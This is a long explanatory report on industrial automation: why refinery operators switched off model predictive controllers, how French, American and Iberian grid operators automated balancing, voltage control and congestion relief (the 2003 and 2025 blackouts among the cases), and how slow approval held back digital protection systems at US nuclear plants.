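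Advanced control also made such emergencies harder to handle. It was profitable because it held the unit close to several limits at once, but this small margin left operators less time to take over when one of its assumptions failed. Conditions then deteriorated quickly, and operators would typically switch the controller off and start the recovery procedure without knowing how bad things already were.

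The operators made mistakes of their own. One was typing 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening, which could upset a plant for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some operators closed a valve in two big steps when the procedure called for half an hour of small ones. A trainer who recorded such shortcuts said he would not raise them with those operators for fear of offending them. Krebsbach and Musliner do not say how often any of this happened, so their anecdotes can't show how much of the lost uptime it explains. They were also arguing for a type of automated assistant that they had helped to develop.

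Guerlain and colleagues concentrated on the screens. They did a cognitive task analysis, a study of what a job requires people to notice, work out and decide. The existing displays had tables of numbers that ran over several pages, and operators could not use them effectively to monitor the controller, diagnose its behaviour or adjust it. Lecture slides on the case, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, include two such pages. One lists dozens of settings for a single temperature. The other is a table of gains with 15 rows and 11 columns. Each gain shows how far a measurement finally moves when one input changes by one unit.

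*Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent application for an improved display, reports that only engineers used tables of gains often. Operators could in principle have used them to work out why the controller had made a move, or what a new limit would do elsewhere in the unit. Operators had to compare columns of figures to see which variables were near their limits.

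The redesign put an overview of the whole controller on one screen. Each variable had a gauge that showed its value against the operators' limits and the wider limits set by engineers. A mark on the gauge showed whether the optimiser was pushing the variable up or down, and small graphs showed its recent history. The slides also list a "what-if" function for trying out a change. Guerlain and colleagues concluded that this design could make the controller much simpler to operate and easier to understand.

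In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues (2021) report hearing from industry contacts that plants had installed the product less widely than expected. They also found that commercial software still had many of the old problems. Better displays may well raise uptime, but neither team reports uptime before and after a change of display.

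### An optimiser with no room to move

One problem Guerlain and colleagues found was that operators tightened the limits on a variable when an instrument was faulty or conditions were unusual, then forgot to widen them once conditions returned to normal, which could take days or weeks.

In *Switching off*, an article for *The Chemical Engineer*, Howard Boder describes being called in by a refinery to look at a large optimisation scheme on a catalytic cracker. Several MPCs ran the reactor, the regenerator that burns deposits off the catalyst, and a series of distillation columns, with one optimiser above them. The optimiser had been off for a long time. Boder found that the operators had gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could adjust, and many of the limits on the measurements that the controllers were supposed to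 push towards the most profitable values. Almost every variable was now held close to its current value, so even a perfect optimiser could have changed very little.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with only two inputs and two measurements, as in a table of gains in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020). Suppose the inputs are the feed and the steam to a distillation column, and the measurements are the impurity of the product and the pressure drop across the column. One extra unit of feed raises the impurity by 2. One extra unit of steam lowers the impurity by 1 and raises the pressure drop by 3. The impurity may rise by at most 4 units, the pressure drop may rise by at most 6, and the owner wants as much feed as possible.

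| Limits in force | Extra steam | Extra feed |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 2 | 3 |
| Operator allows no rise in pressure drop | 0 | 2 |
| Operator also allows at most 0.5 more feed | 0 | 0.5 |

With the original limits, the optimiser adds 2 units of steam, which uses up the allowance for pressure drop. It can then add 3 units of feed, because 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Two cautious changes by the operator remove five-sixths of the gain, even though the controller's uptime is still 100 per cent.

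In a full-sized controller, the optimiser can hold as many measurements at their limits as there are inputs free to move, so each pinned input reduces that number by one. Elnawawi and colleagues add that pinning a measurement by mistake can be worse, because the controller may cut the feed to keep that measurement within its new range. The operator then sees the controller reducing production for no apparent reason.

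Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. Some sites lock most of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. If they switch it off, the engineers have to deal with the cause. Few sites do this, and Boder concedes that it may discourage good operators from thinking about which limits matter. Most sites let operators change the limits freely and depend on training and discipline. Those sites can also use tools that work out which limits to relax to get the optimiser moving again.

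### When the operators were right

Some controllers used models that no longer matched the plant. Even deposits in a heat exchanger can make a controller do too much or too little, or act at the wrong time. Shook notes that a large controller contains hundreds of models, and that finding the faulty one can take days or weeks.

A change in the market can have a similar effect. While a plant can sell everything it makes, the controller raises production until it reaches one set of limits. When demand falls and the aim becomes lower costs, different limits matter, and the controller may perform poorly under conditions where nobody has tested it.

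Engineers fix a stale model by testing the plant again, which used to mean disturbing the process for days with the controller off. Newer software runs the test by making small changes while the controller keeps running. Forbes and colleagues report that engineers at a Saudi Aramco refinery retested a reformer, a unit that makes high-octane petrol components, by moving seven inputs at once. The test took about four days, much less than the original. Engineers still had to examine the new models before using them and understand what had changed in the plant. Forbes and colleagues also recommend simple models where possible, so that a non-expert can see whether the numbers are plausible.

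Operators also had good reason to distrust a controller with bad instruments. If a valve sticks or an analyser drifts, the MPC calculates accurately from wrong readings. Shook cites several studies that found engineers could significantly improve 40 to 80 per cent of a plant's basic control loops. Projects usually begin by repairing valves and retuning loops, but this work has to continue afterwards. Shook describes plants with several hundred loops for each maintenance worker. He recommends monitoring software that traces a problem in the MPC to the loop or instrument responsible. He had an interest in selling it, though he also argues that good organisation matters more than technology.

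Some controllers were flawed from the start. Boder describes designs that omitted a limit operators cared about, or a link between two variables. He advises engineers to meet with several shift operators before building a controller and ask them which variables they adjust by hand and what they do when the unit reaches a limit. He also prefers smaller controllers, because operators tend to switch off the whole controller when one part works badly.

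Switching the controller off is often the correct response in an emergency. McCormick says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations at all. More uptime would not be an improvement at such times, and setting operators a target of 100 per cent uptime would be risky. Practice at running the unit without the controller helps, and Bainbridge had also recommended simulators for this.

### When the controller was right

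A good controller can make moves that look like mistakes to operators. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance makes the paper too wet at both. With a separate control loop for each section, moisture at the first point returns to its set point, but steam in the second section reaches its maximum and the paper stays too wet there. A model predictive controller dries the paper past its target in the first section so that it ends up closer to target in the second. An operator used to separate loops sees the extra drying as overshoot.

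Larger controllers are harder to follow. The MPC on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 108 variables, and Elnawawi and colleagues count more than 400 trend lines that someone might have to inspect. In January 2020 the controller suddenly cut the feed to the cracker. Too much ethane had collected in a downstream column that removes it, probably because the refinery was processing lighter crude oil, and the controller had been adding steam for several hours to boil it off. The pressure drop across the column then surged, and the controller reduced the feed to relieve it.

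In another case at Burnaby, in September 2019, the controller repeatedly lowered the reaction temperature to maintain a pressure difference that stops oil vapour from flowing back into the regenerator, where it could explode. The adjustment it normally used for this had reached its limit. An operator who restored the temperature would have had to maintain the pressure difference in some other way.

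To find these explanations, the researchers plotted which variables had reached or left their limits around the time of each event. They discarded the variables that had not changed, leaving about 30 of the 108 in the first case, and then checked how the rest affected one another. They got informal comments on the method from plant engineers but did not formally test it with users.

Some distrust of the controllers has little to do with any particular move they make. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* describes staff who wrongly blame the controller for an incident and disable it. It recommends that the vendor and the plant together review regular reports on how long the controller and each of its inputs are in use. Boder has also met operators who prefer to run the unit themselves, much as some drivers dislike cruise control. Others had missed the training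 because they were on leave or usually worked outside the control room. He considers missed training a legitimate reason to switch off even a sound controller.

Boder recommends a day in a classroom with a simulator, plus instruction at the control panel for every operator on every shift. Training often falls well short of this. *Shadow operator* (2023) says that the usual training leaves out advanced control algorithms, and proposes a course built around an industrial MPC for air separation plants.

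Forbes and colleagues also suggest showing operators where the controller expects the process to go, and which limits are keeping a measurement off target. But *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* cites a study in which operators who were shown a model's predictions about a battery came to trust the model less, perhaps rightly, because they often noticed that the predictions didn't match the battery's actual condition.

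Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras have tried to study this subject more rigorously. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) describe a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator, nine measurements and nine valves. An MPC adjusts the temperature set points to control the product's composition, and the researchers can introduce faults. The testbed records every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and can also take data from eye trackers and brain-wave sensors. The eye-tracking data could show what an operator was looking at just before switching off the controller. In their conference summary, the researchers promise observations of several people at work but give no results.

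A later project at the same institute tried to explain the controller's moves. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC on a simulated reactor, then used a method from game theory to divide each move among the measurements that contributed to it. The method replaces many different sets of measurements with their normal values, one set at a time, and calculates each measurement's share from the resulting changes in the predicted move. In a simple linear controller, each share would be the measurement's weight multiplied by its distance from normal.

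When the researchers gradually changed the feed concentration, the method attributed most of the controller's response to that change, a smaller part to the outlet concentration, and none to the feed temperature, which had not changed. These answers are sensible, but the controller had only one input to adjust, and no operators took part. The method explains the neural network that imitates the MPC rather than the MPC itself, so an explanation could be wrong wherever the two differ.

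### The decline of plant-wide optimisers

Engineers call the automatic optimiser above the MPCs real-time optimisation (RTO). The software usually waits until the plant is steady, corrects the measurements to make them consistent, and adjusts a detailed model to match current conditions. It then calculates new targets and sends them to the MPCs.

The wait is a serious weakness because, as McCormick points out, this kind of optimiser can run only under steady conditions. If a plant takes four hours to settle and something disturbs it every three, the optimiser never runs. Its model also needs chemical engineering equations for the whole process, so there is more to keep up to date than in an MPC, and fewer people know how to maintain it.

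RTO also works less well when operators switch off the controllers below it. Suppose an optimiser covers five units, each with an MPC that is on 86 per cent of the time, and the controllers go off independently. All five are on together 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). The optimiser may still be useful with four, but its calculations have to allow for the missing one.

Lu and Skogestad both say such optimisers are rare in the industry, but neither shows how many owners installed one and later stopped using it. Shook's estimate of lost value does cover RTO as well as MPC.

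McCormick prefers an optimiser that works from the MPCs' own models and recalculates at regular intervals, without waiting for the plant to settle.

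## Which parts of the electricity grid were automated and which were left to people

American utilities automated the matching of generation to demand before any refinery had a digital computer. Two other jobs in the same control rooms, holding voltage steady and relieving overloaded lines, stayed with people in many countries. Both went badly wrong in two of this century's largest blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

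### How automatic generation control works

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. When they produce too little, their generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its scheduled value (60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe). The grid's basic control is the governor on each generator, which then lets in more steam or water. Governors stop the fall within seconds but leave the frequency slightly low.

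Automatic generation control works one layer up. A large grid consists of areas joined by tie lines, each with an operator responsible for balancing it. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre calculates how far the area is out of balance and sends new set points to some of the area's power stations, in closed loop.

The measure of imbalance is the area control error (ACE). An early balancing standard from NERC, the body that writes reliability rules for North American grids, defines it as

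ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

NI_A is the actual net flow out of the area over its tie lines, and NI_S is the scheduled flow. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies, and I_ME corrects for meter error. B, the frequency bias, is the expected change in the area's output, in megawatts (MW), for each 0.1 Hz change in frequency. It is negative because output rises when frequency falls. The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

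Suppose two areas have agreed to exchange no power. The small one has a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz and the large one −400. A power station in the large area fails, removing 100 MW. Together the areas respond with 5,000 MW per hertz, so the frequency settles 0.02 Hz below normal. Governors in the large area add 80 MW and those in the small area add 20 MW, which flows to the large area.

| | Small area (MW) | Large area (MW) |
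|---|---|---|
| Actual minus scheduled flow out | +20 | −20 |
| Frequency term, −10B(F_A − F_S) | −20 | −80 |
| Area control error | 0 | −100 |

The large area's error equals the 100 MW it has lost, and its computer signals other stations to replace that power. The small area's error is zero, so its computer does not change the set points, even though unscheduled power is flowing out of the area. As the replacement power arrives, the frequency recovers and the governors in the small area reduce their generators' output. The errors are exactly 100 MW and zero only when each area's bias matches its real response.

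### Why balancing was easy to hand over

Dispatchers used to watch a frequency meter and telephone the power stations. Demand changes faster than anyone can make phone calls, and the work never stops, so few people had reason to defend the manual method.

The signal is also simple. It is a single number whose sign shows whether to raise or lower output, and a dispatcher can check it by hand. A refinery operator could not check the 108 variables of the Burnaby controller that way. The signal's simplicity also makes it easy for new kinds of equipment to take part. The French energy regulator CRE's *Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025) records that batteries certified for the fastest frequency reserve grew from 332 MW in 2022 to 689 MW in 2024, when France needed 486 MW. Batteries also account for 8 per cent of activations in the slower reserve, which performs the same function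 as automatic generation control.

Neighbours also had a reason to insist on it, because a frequency error affects everyone connected to the grid and the formula shows which area caused it. The North American standards body NAESB describes managing this error as each balancing authority's obligation. NERC's test multiplies an area's error by the frequency error at the same moment and averages the result over 12 months. An area does badly if its errors tend to push the frequency further from schedule. The test measures results, so operators can choose their own equipment.

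These standards became legally binding in the United States in 2007, decades after utilities had automated the task, so regulation can't explain the early adoption, though it may have kept slower utilities compliant since. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later approved a newer version in its *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard*.

### Voltage has no single number

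Frequency is practically the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from one substation to the next. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth to create electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it and lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, so a power station 300 kilometres away can do little to correct a local voltage.

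Large generators can adjust their reactive power continuously, and most have an automatic regulator that does so to hold the voltage at their terminals. Grid companies own shunt reactors (coils that absorb a fixed amount of reactive power while connected) and capacitors, which supply it. A person or an automatic system has to decide when to connect these devices.

France automated the coordination of generators early. Électricité de France, which then owned both the power stations and the grid, introduced regional voltage control from around 1980. Its engineers divided the grid into zones and chose a pilot point in each, a substation whose voltage is a fair guide to the rest of the zone. A computer compares the voltage there with its set point. From the size of the error and how long it has lasted, the computer calculates a level, N, between −1 and 1, and sends it to every participating generator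 in the zone. Each generator then aims for

Q = N × Q_max

where Q_max is the most reactive power that it can supply or absorb. If N is −0.4, a generator that can absorb 200 megavars (the unit of reactive power) absorbs 80, and one that can absorb 100 absorbs 40. Because they share a level, one generator does not supply reactive power while its neighbour absorbs it. Zones that strongly affected one another caused difficulties, and in the late 1990s the company introduced a version in western France that controlled several pilot points together. Dispatchers still chose the target voltages.

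The automation works only if there is enough equipment for it to control. RTE (2025), the company that now runs France's high-voltage grid, plans to add about 1,000 megavars of reactors a year until 2030, mainly to prevent excessive voltages. It estimates that equipment for voltage and stability will cost €1.9 billion, assuming wind and solar farms do more of the regulating. In the meantime, RTE pays producers to help, and its contracts to deal with high voltage in the south-west cost €18.1 million in 2025, according to CRE's *Délibération n°2026-104* (2026).

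### Relieving overloaded lines in France

A power line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags. Grid operators therefore try to run the system so that it could lose any one line without overloading the others. This can mean using less cheap power all day to guard against a rare failure.

Slides from RTE (2018) give a small example in which wind farms could produce 40 MW at a place where customers use 2 MW and two lines can each carry away 15 MW.

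| Method | Wind output with both lines working (MW) | Wind output after one line fails (MW) | Wind power lost while both lines work (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit output in advance | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Automatic controller | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| Automatic controller and battery | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The wind farms can use both lines fully because the controller will quickly cut their output if one line fails. In the last row, the battery absorbs 8 MW in normal running and 23 MW after the failure. At that higher rate it would store 23 MWh in an hour, so a long outage would eventually fill it.

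RTE calls its controllers NAZA, a French abbreviation for new adaptive zone controllers. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Alexandre Parisot, 2025) describes a closed-loop system for the 63 and 90 kilovolt (kV) network. Each controller covers about ten substations and plans its corrections using MPC, the method refineries had adopted.

Published simulations show how a controller of this kind can work. *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) models part of western France where new wind farms were likely to overload a line. The controller measures the power flow and the temperature of the lines it protects, and calculates a plan for a battery and two sites where it can cut wind output. It then applies the first step of the plan plus a correction proportional to the gap between the measured state and the planned one:

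control = planned control + K × (measured state − planned state)

The fixed gain K keeps the lines close to the plan when the forecast is slightly wrong. Controlling temperature rather than current allows brief overloads, which are safe because a line takes minutes to heat up. The simulated battery could charge at 15 MW and hold 30 MWh, and the controller could cut output at one of the wind sites by up to 30 MW. Another paper, *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas*, adds yes-or-no variables to the calculation because some features of curtailment and storage do not fit a linear model.

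In Parisot's scheme, the central control room works on a scale of days to minutes and sends set points to the zone controllers, which act within seconds. Substation protection acts in milliseconds as a last resort to keep equipment and people safe. Control-room staff thus set the controller's targets and can monitor it on a display. Parisot does not say who may suspend a controller or cancel one of its orders.

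RTE favoured automatic curtailment for financial reasons. Its 2019 grid plan, RTE (2019), concluded that combining it with ordinary lines would be the best solution until 2030. The company stopped building lines to carry all the wind and solar power that could be produced, and accepted that it would sometimes have to pay producers to cut back. CRE cites RTE's estimate that this policy made room for 18,000 MW of new capacity between 2021 and 2024 and saved about €1.8 billion in investment. Curtailment cost around €15 million a year.

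Few of those savings can have come from NAZA, because the controllers were still rare. RTE (2026), in a joint review with the French state, counts 8 in service at the end of 2023 and 18 a year later, while CRE counts 15 at the end of 2024. RTE deployed another 14 in 2025, which brings the total to 29 or 32. CRE has set targets for 40 more by the end of 2028. It pays RTE €250,000 for each controller above target and deducts the same amount for each one below it. RTE exceeded its 2025 target by four and earned a bonus of €1 million.

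Curtailment has still grown, from at most 0.16 per cent of renewable output in 2022 to at least 0.52 per cent in 2024, above the national target of 0.3 per cent. A controller that cuts output only when necessary reduces the waste at a given site, but RTE is also connecting more wind and solar farms to a grid it no longer sizes for their full output.

France has also had less congestion than some of its neighbours. To avoid overloading lines, Germany changed the planned output of power stations by 24 to 32 terawatt-hours a year between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of €1.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year. France changed about 2 terawatt-hours in 2024, at a cost of around €150 million. RTE expects this to rise to as much as 8 terawatt-hours and about €500 million a year by 2035, so it will probably have more reason to automate.

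### Ohio, August 2003

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on its control-room operators to relieve overloaded lines. The operators needed software to detect an overload, and on 14 August 2003 two separate pieces of that software failed.

The first failure was at the Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw the region. Its state estimator used thousands of measurements, some missing or wrong, to find the voltages and power flows that fitted them best. Other software used this estimate to simulate what would happen if a line failed. From about 12:15 the estimator could not find a good fit, because its data did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, which were set for every five minutes, to look for the problem. The analyst fixed it but forgot to switch the runs back on. The organisation did not have a full working analysis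 again until about 16:04.

At 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Nobody there noticed, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Bainbridge had warned about unnoticed alarm failures 20 years earlier.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines in the Cleveland area touched trees and disconnected, although each was carrying less than its rated load. Their power shifted to the remaining lines. At about 16:06, automatic protection disconnected another line because the heavy current and low voltage on it resembled a short circuit. The failure spread across eight US states and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

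The joint US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines tripped would have stopped the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators could have ordered the cut if they had understood the danger, and the area had no system to make it automatically. This is a good argument for automating such cuts, but automatic protection also helped spread the blackout, because each device acted on what it measured locally.

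Before 2005, American utilities followed NERC's reliability standards voluntarily. That year Congress provided for binding standards, and FERC approved the first set in 2007 in Order No. 693 (cited in FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*). Companies that broke them could now be fined. The standards included rules on operator training, tree clearance and information sharing. For the most part, they required people to be better informed and did not require computers to relieve overloaded lines.

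### Spain, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Restoring supply took around 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. The blackout was the first in Europe in which excessive voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another.

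ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says that staff at Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, connected and disconnected shunt reactors and capacitors manually to control voltage. On the day of the blackout, power on the grid began to oscillate, and voltages dipped so low that staff had to disconnect some of the reactors. Red Eléctrica and the French operator, RTE, calmed the oscillations by following an agreed procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose.

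At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff needed time to process each manual operation and could not connect the rest soon enough.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
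| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Some of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic schemes that cut off customers operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. They are designed to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage.

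Many of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps a plant's reactive power in constant proportion to its output. A solar farm that absorbs 20 megavars while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output drops to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. A quick reduction in output therefore pushed the voltage up, and the plants did not adjust their reactive power to lower it.

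Conventional power stations had to follow their reactive-power reference at least 75 per cent of the time. The rule set no response time, and stations faced no economic consequence for falling short. Some did fall short, although the panel notes that they may have had exemptions. The panel also found, according to pv magazine, that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

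Spain also had very little operating margin. It allowed up to 435 kV on its main network, while Portugal allowed 420 kV. According to Katia Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, some generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left a margin of 5 kV at best.

Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that its reactors and capacitors worked properly, but that static devices cannot replace the continuous control that generators were supposed to provide. This argument is fair for the final seconds, when voltage was changing quickly, but less convincing for the minutes before, when much of the reactor capacity was unused. Automatic switching would probably have connected more of it, though the panel names several interacting causes and does not claim that any single remedy would have prevented the blackout.

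UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the key problem was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have prevented the blackout.

In June 2025, less than two months after the blackout, Spain's regulator approved a new procedure that allows renewable plants to regulate voltage actively. The change had been under discussion for years. The panel has since recommended changes to permitted voltages, generators' control modes and protection settings. It also recommended defence plans that can cope with rapid voltage changes.

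### Did regulation hold automatic voltage control back?

Modern inverters, the electronics that connect solar farms to the grid, can adjust reactive power in response to voltage, and ENTSO-E says the solutions its panel recommends are already technically available. But Spanish rules let renewable plants keep a fixed ratio of reactive to active power instead. An owner who spent money on better control would have helped the whole grid and earned little from it. The regulator quickly approved a change after the blackout, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

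Regulation is a much weaker explanation for why the reactors were switched by hand. The panel describes manual switching as Spain's practice and cites no rule that required it. The reactors were part of the grid, so Red Eléctrica could apparently have automated them without waiting for generators to change. The panel does not explain why Red Eléctrica had not done so. Manual switching had perhaps worked well enough while large conventional power stations ran most of the time and kept the voltage steady themselves.

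Ownership probably also affected what was automated. When Électricité de France introduced regional voltage control, it could install the computers, adjust the generators and collect the savings itself. Red Eléctrica had to get the same service from separate companies, so rules and payments were far more important. American utilities automated balancing across company boundaries under voluntary standards, but they had a simple formula for identifying which company was at fault. Voltage control has no equally convenient measure, because how much a generator can help depends on its location.

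The French regulator, CRE, has sped up automation by paying for it. The grid operator, RTE, gains or loses €250,000 on each zone controller, whereas Spain's power stations faced no economic consequence for missing their voltage targets. CRE's bonus applies to overloaded lines, however, so it does not prove that a similar payment would have worked for voltage in Spain.

Liability for the blackout remains disputed. ENTSO-E's panel left the question to national authorities. RTE billed Red Eléctrica €26.7 million for emergency measures RTE took during the blackout, and Red Eléctrica is contesting the bill. As of May 2026, CRE was keeping the sum out of French grid charges until the two companies settled the dispute.

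## Nuclear plants and the cost of approval for digital control

The owner of a US nuclear plant who wants to install digital protection equipment may wait years for permission, because the change needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The NRC wrote in January 2026 that much of the operating fleet still relied on analogue controls (NRC, 2026). Analogue equipment carries a measurement as a voltage or current and compares it with a limit in fixed circuits, while digital equipment turns the measurement into a number and processes it with software.

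### Ordinary control went digital first

The long delays affected protection systems, which shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling. These are separate from ordinary control systems, as safety systems are in a refinery. Duke Energy's Oconee station in South Carolina, which started up in 1973, converted its control and protection systems to digital equipment many years apart.

In the 1990s, single faults in Oconee's analogue control equipment upset the plant or shut it down. Manufacturers had been dropping support for such equipment since the 1980s, according to the trade magazine POWER. In 2000, Duke got permission to run the station until 2034. Duke replaced the integrated control system in 1998, the water treatment controls in 2000, the turbine controls in 2004 and the control rod drives in 2008, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International. It could change non-safety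 systems without amending its licence. Oconee's first digital protection system was not installed until 2011.

### How four channels can fail as one

Oconee's reactor protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors and power supply. It shuts the reactor down when any two of them detect a value beyond its limit, so it fails only if at least three channels miss the danger. Suppose that each channel fails on one demand in 100 and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least three fail together is

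4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about one demand in 250,000.

The calculation is wrong if a single fault, such as a programming mistake copied into every channel, can disable all the channels at once. This is called a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from such a mistake. All four channels then fail together on one demand in 1,000. Independent failures add only about three failures per million demands, so the system fails about 250 times as often as first calculated.

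A backup built on different software would help, but better hardware or more channels running the same software would not. If the backup failed on one demand in 100, the main system failed on about one in 1,000, and the two shared no faults, both would fail on about one demand in 100,000.

Analogue channels can also fail together, from causes such as heat or a manufacturing defect, but engineers can test them more conclusively. Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, explain that an analogue circuit behaves continuously, so tests at a sample of inputs, together with a physical model, give a good idea of what it will do between those inputs. A small mistake in software can cause unexpected behaviour at an input that nobody tried. In the 1990s the NRC therefore decided that testing was not enough and that its staff would also judge how carefully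 the supplier had specified, written and checked the software.

In 1993 the agency's governing commissioners adopted a policy on shared faults, summarised in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022). An applicant had to show that the plant would cope with each accident in its safety analysis even if a shared fault struck the digital system at the same time. If the fault could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide another means of protection that was unlikely to suffer the same fault. Operators also needed independent displays and manual controls in the main control room. A National Research Council committee reviewed the policy in 1997 and agreed with it.

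### Oconee, 2003 to 2013

In 2000 the NRC gave general approval to several digital platforms, including Areva's Teleperm XS, but each plant still needed its own approval to use one. Duke's managers authorised the Oconee project in 2003. The company applied to the NRC in 2006, then withdrew the application because Areva was still designing the software and hardware and the NRC wanted to see final documents.

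Duke applied again in January 2008 and got its approval in January 2010. The review involved 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application and four audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany. Nuclear Engineering International attributes most of the delay to Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-standing guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. For example, Areva wanted to check the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC eventually accepted factory tests instead, to avoid delaying the project further.

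The regulator caused some of the delay. It had never reviewed a complete digital protection system, and it issued new guidance while Duke was preparing its documents. Areva had also changed Teleperm since 2000, so the general approval was out of date and Duke had to describe every change. Duke made the process harder by adopting a new fire-protection standard at the same time, which the American Nuclear Society reports was a bigger challenge than Duke had expected.

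Areva finished the installation at the first reactor in June 2011 and at the last in December 2013, according to a later report in Nuclear Engineering International. The whole project took about ten years.

### Limerick, 2021 to 2026

Plant owners continued to tell the NRC that they hesitated to propose digital projects because reviews were slow and unpredictable. In December 2018 the agency introduced an alternate review process that required one main submission instead of two and gave a decision earlier in the design. Inspectors would check some of the remaining work later. NRC staff expected the new process to be faster.

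Approval was fast at Waterford in Louisiana. Entergy applied in August 2020 to upgrade the computers that calculate how close the reactor core is to its limits, and the NRC approved the upgrade a year later. But those computers were already digital, and they were only one part of the plant's protection equipment.

Limerick, in Pennsylvania, was a much bigger test. Its two reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990 and are licensed until 2044 and 2049. The owner, Constellation, wanted one digital system to replace the separate analogue systems that shut down the reactor, close off its steam lines and start emergency cooling. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) also lists a diverse protection system, which runs on the plant's ordinary control platform.

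Constellation applied on 26 September 2022. Slides from a public meeting that November describe gaps that NRC staff had found in the application (NRC, 2022), but the staff accepted it for review in December. A year after applying, Constellation had to replace the entire submission because it had put proprietary information in the public version. The approval letter, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplementary letters.

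| | Oconee | Waterford | Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Reactor shutdown and emergency systems | Core protection calculators | Several protection systems merged into one |
| Successful application | January 2008 | August 2020 | September 2022 |
| Approval | January 2010 | August 2021 | January 2026 |
| Length of review | 24 months | 12 months | 39 months |

Limerick's review took 15 months longer than Oconee's, although it used a process meant to save time. Limerick's larger scope probably explains some of the difference. When the approval came, Constellation still had to finish testing the hardware for earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference, which the licence requires before the first reactor restarts with the new system.

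Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the project at $167 million. Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick* reports that the US Department of Energy agreed in October 2021 to contribute $50 million. That is about 30 per cent of the cost if both figures cover the same work.

The approval also created a licensing task. Limerick had permission to use risk calculations to decide how long certain failed equipment could stay out of service. Because the new system was so complex, Constellation went back to fixed time limits for some of it while engineers updated the risk model. It applied for the flexible limits again in its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (July 2026).

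### A looser policy on shared faults

On 25 May 2023 the commissioners relaxed the 1993 policy. The new text, in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), allows an applicant to show that a shared fault would add little risk, or that other measures would prevent it or limit the damage. If the risk is significant and those measures are inadequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse system.

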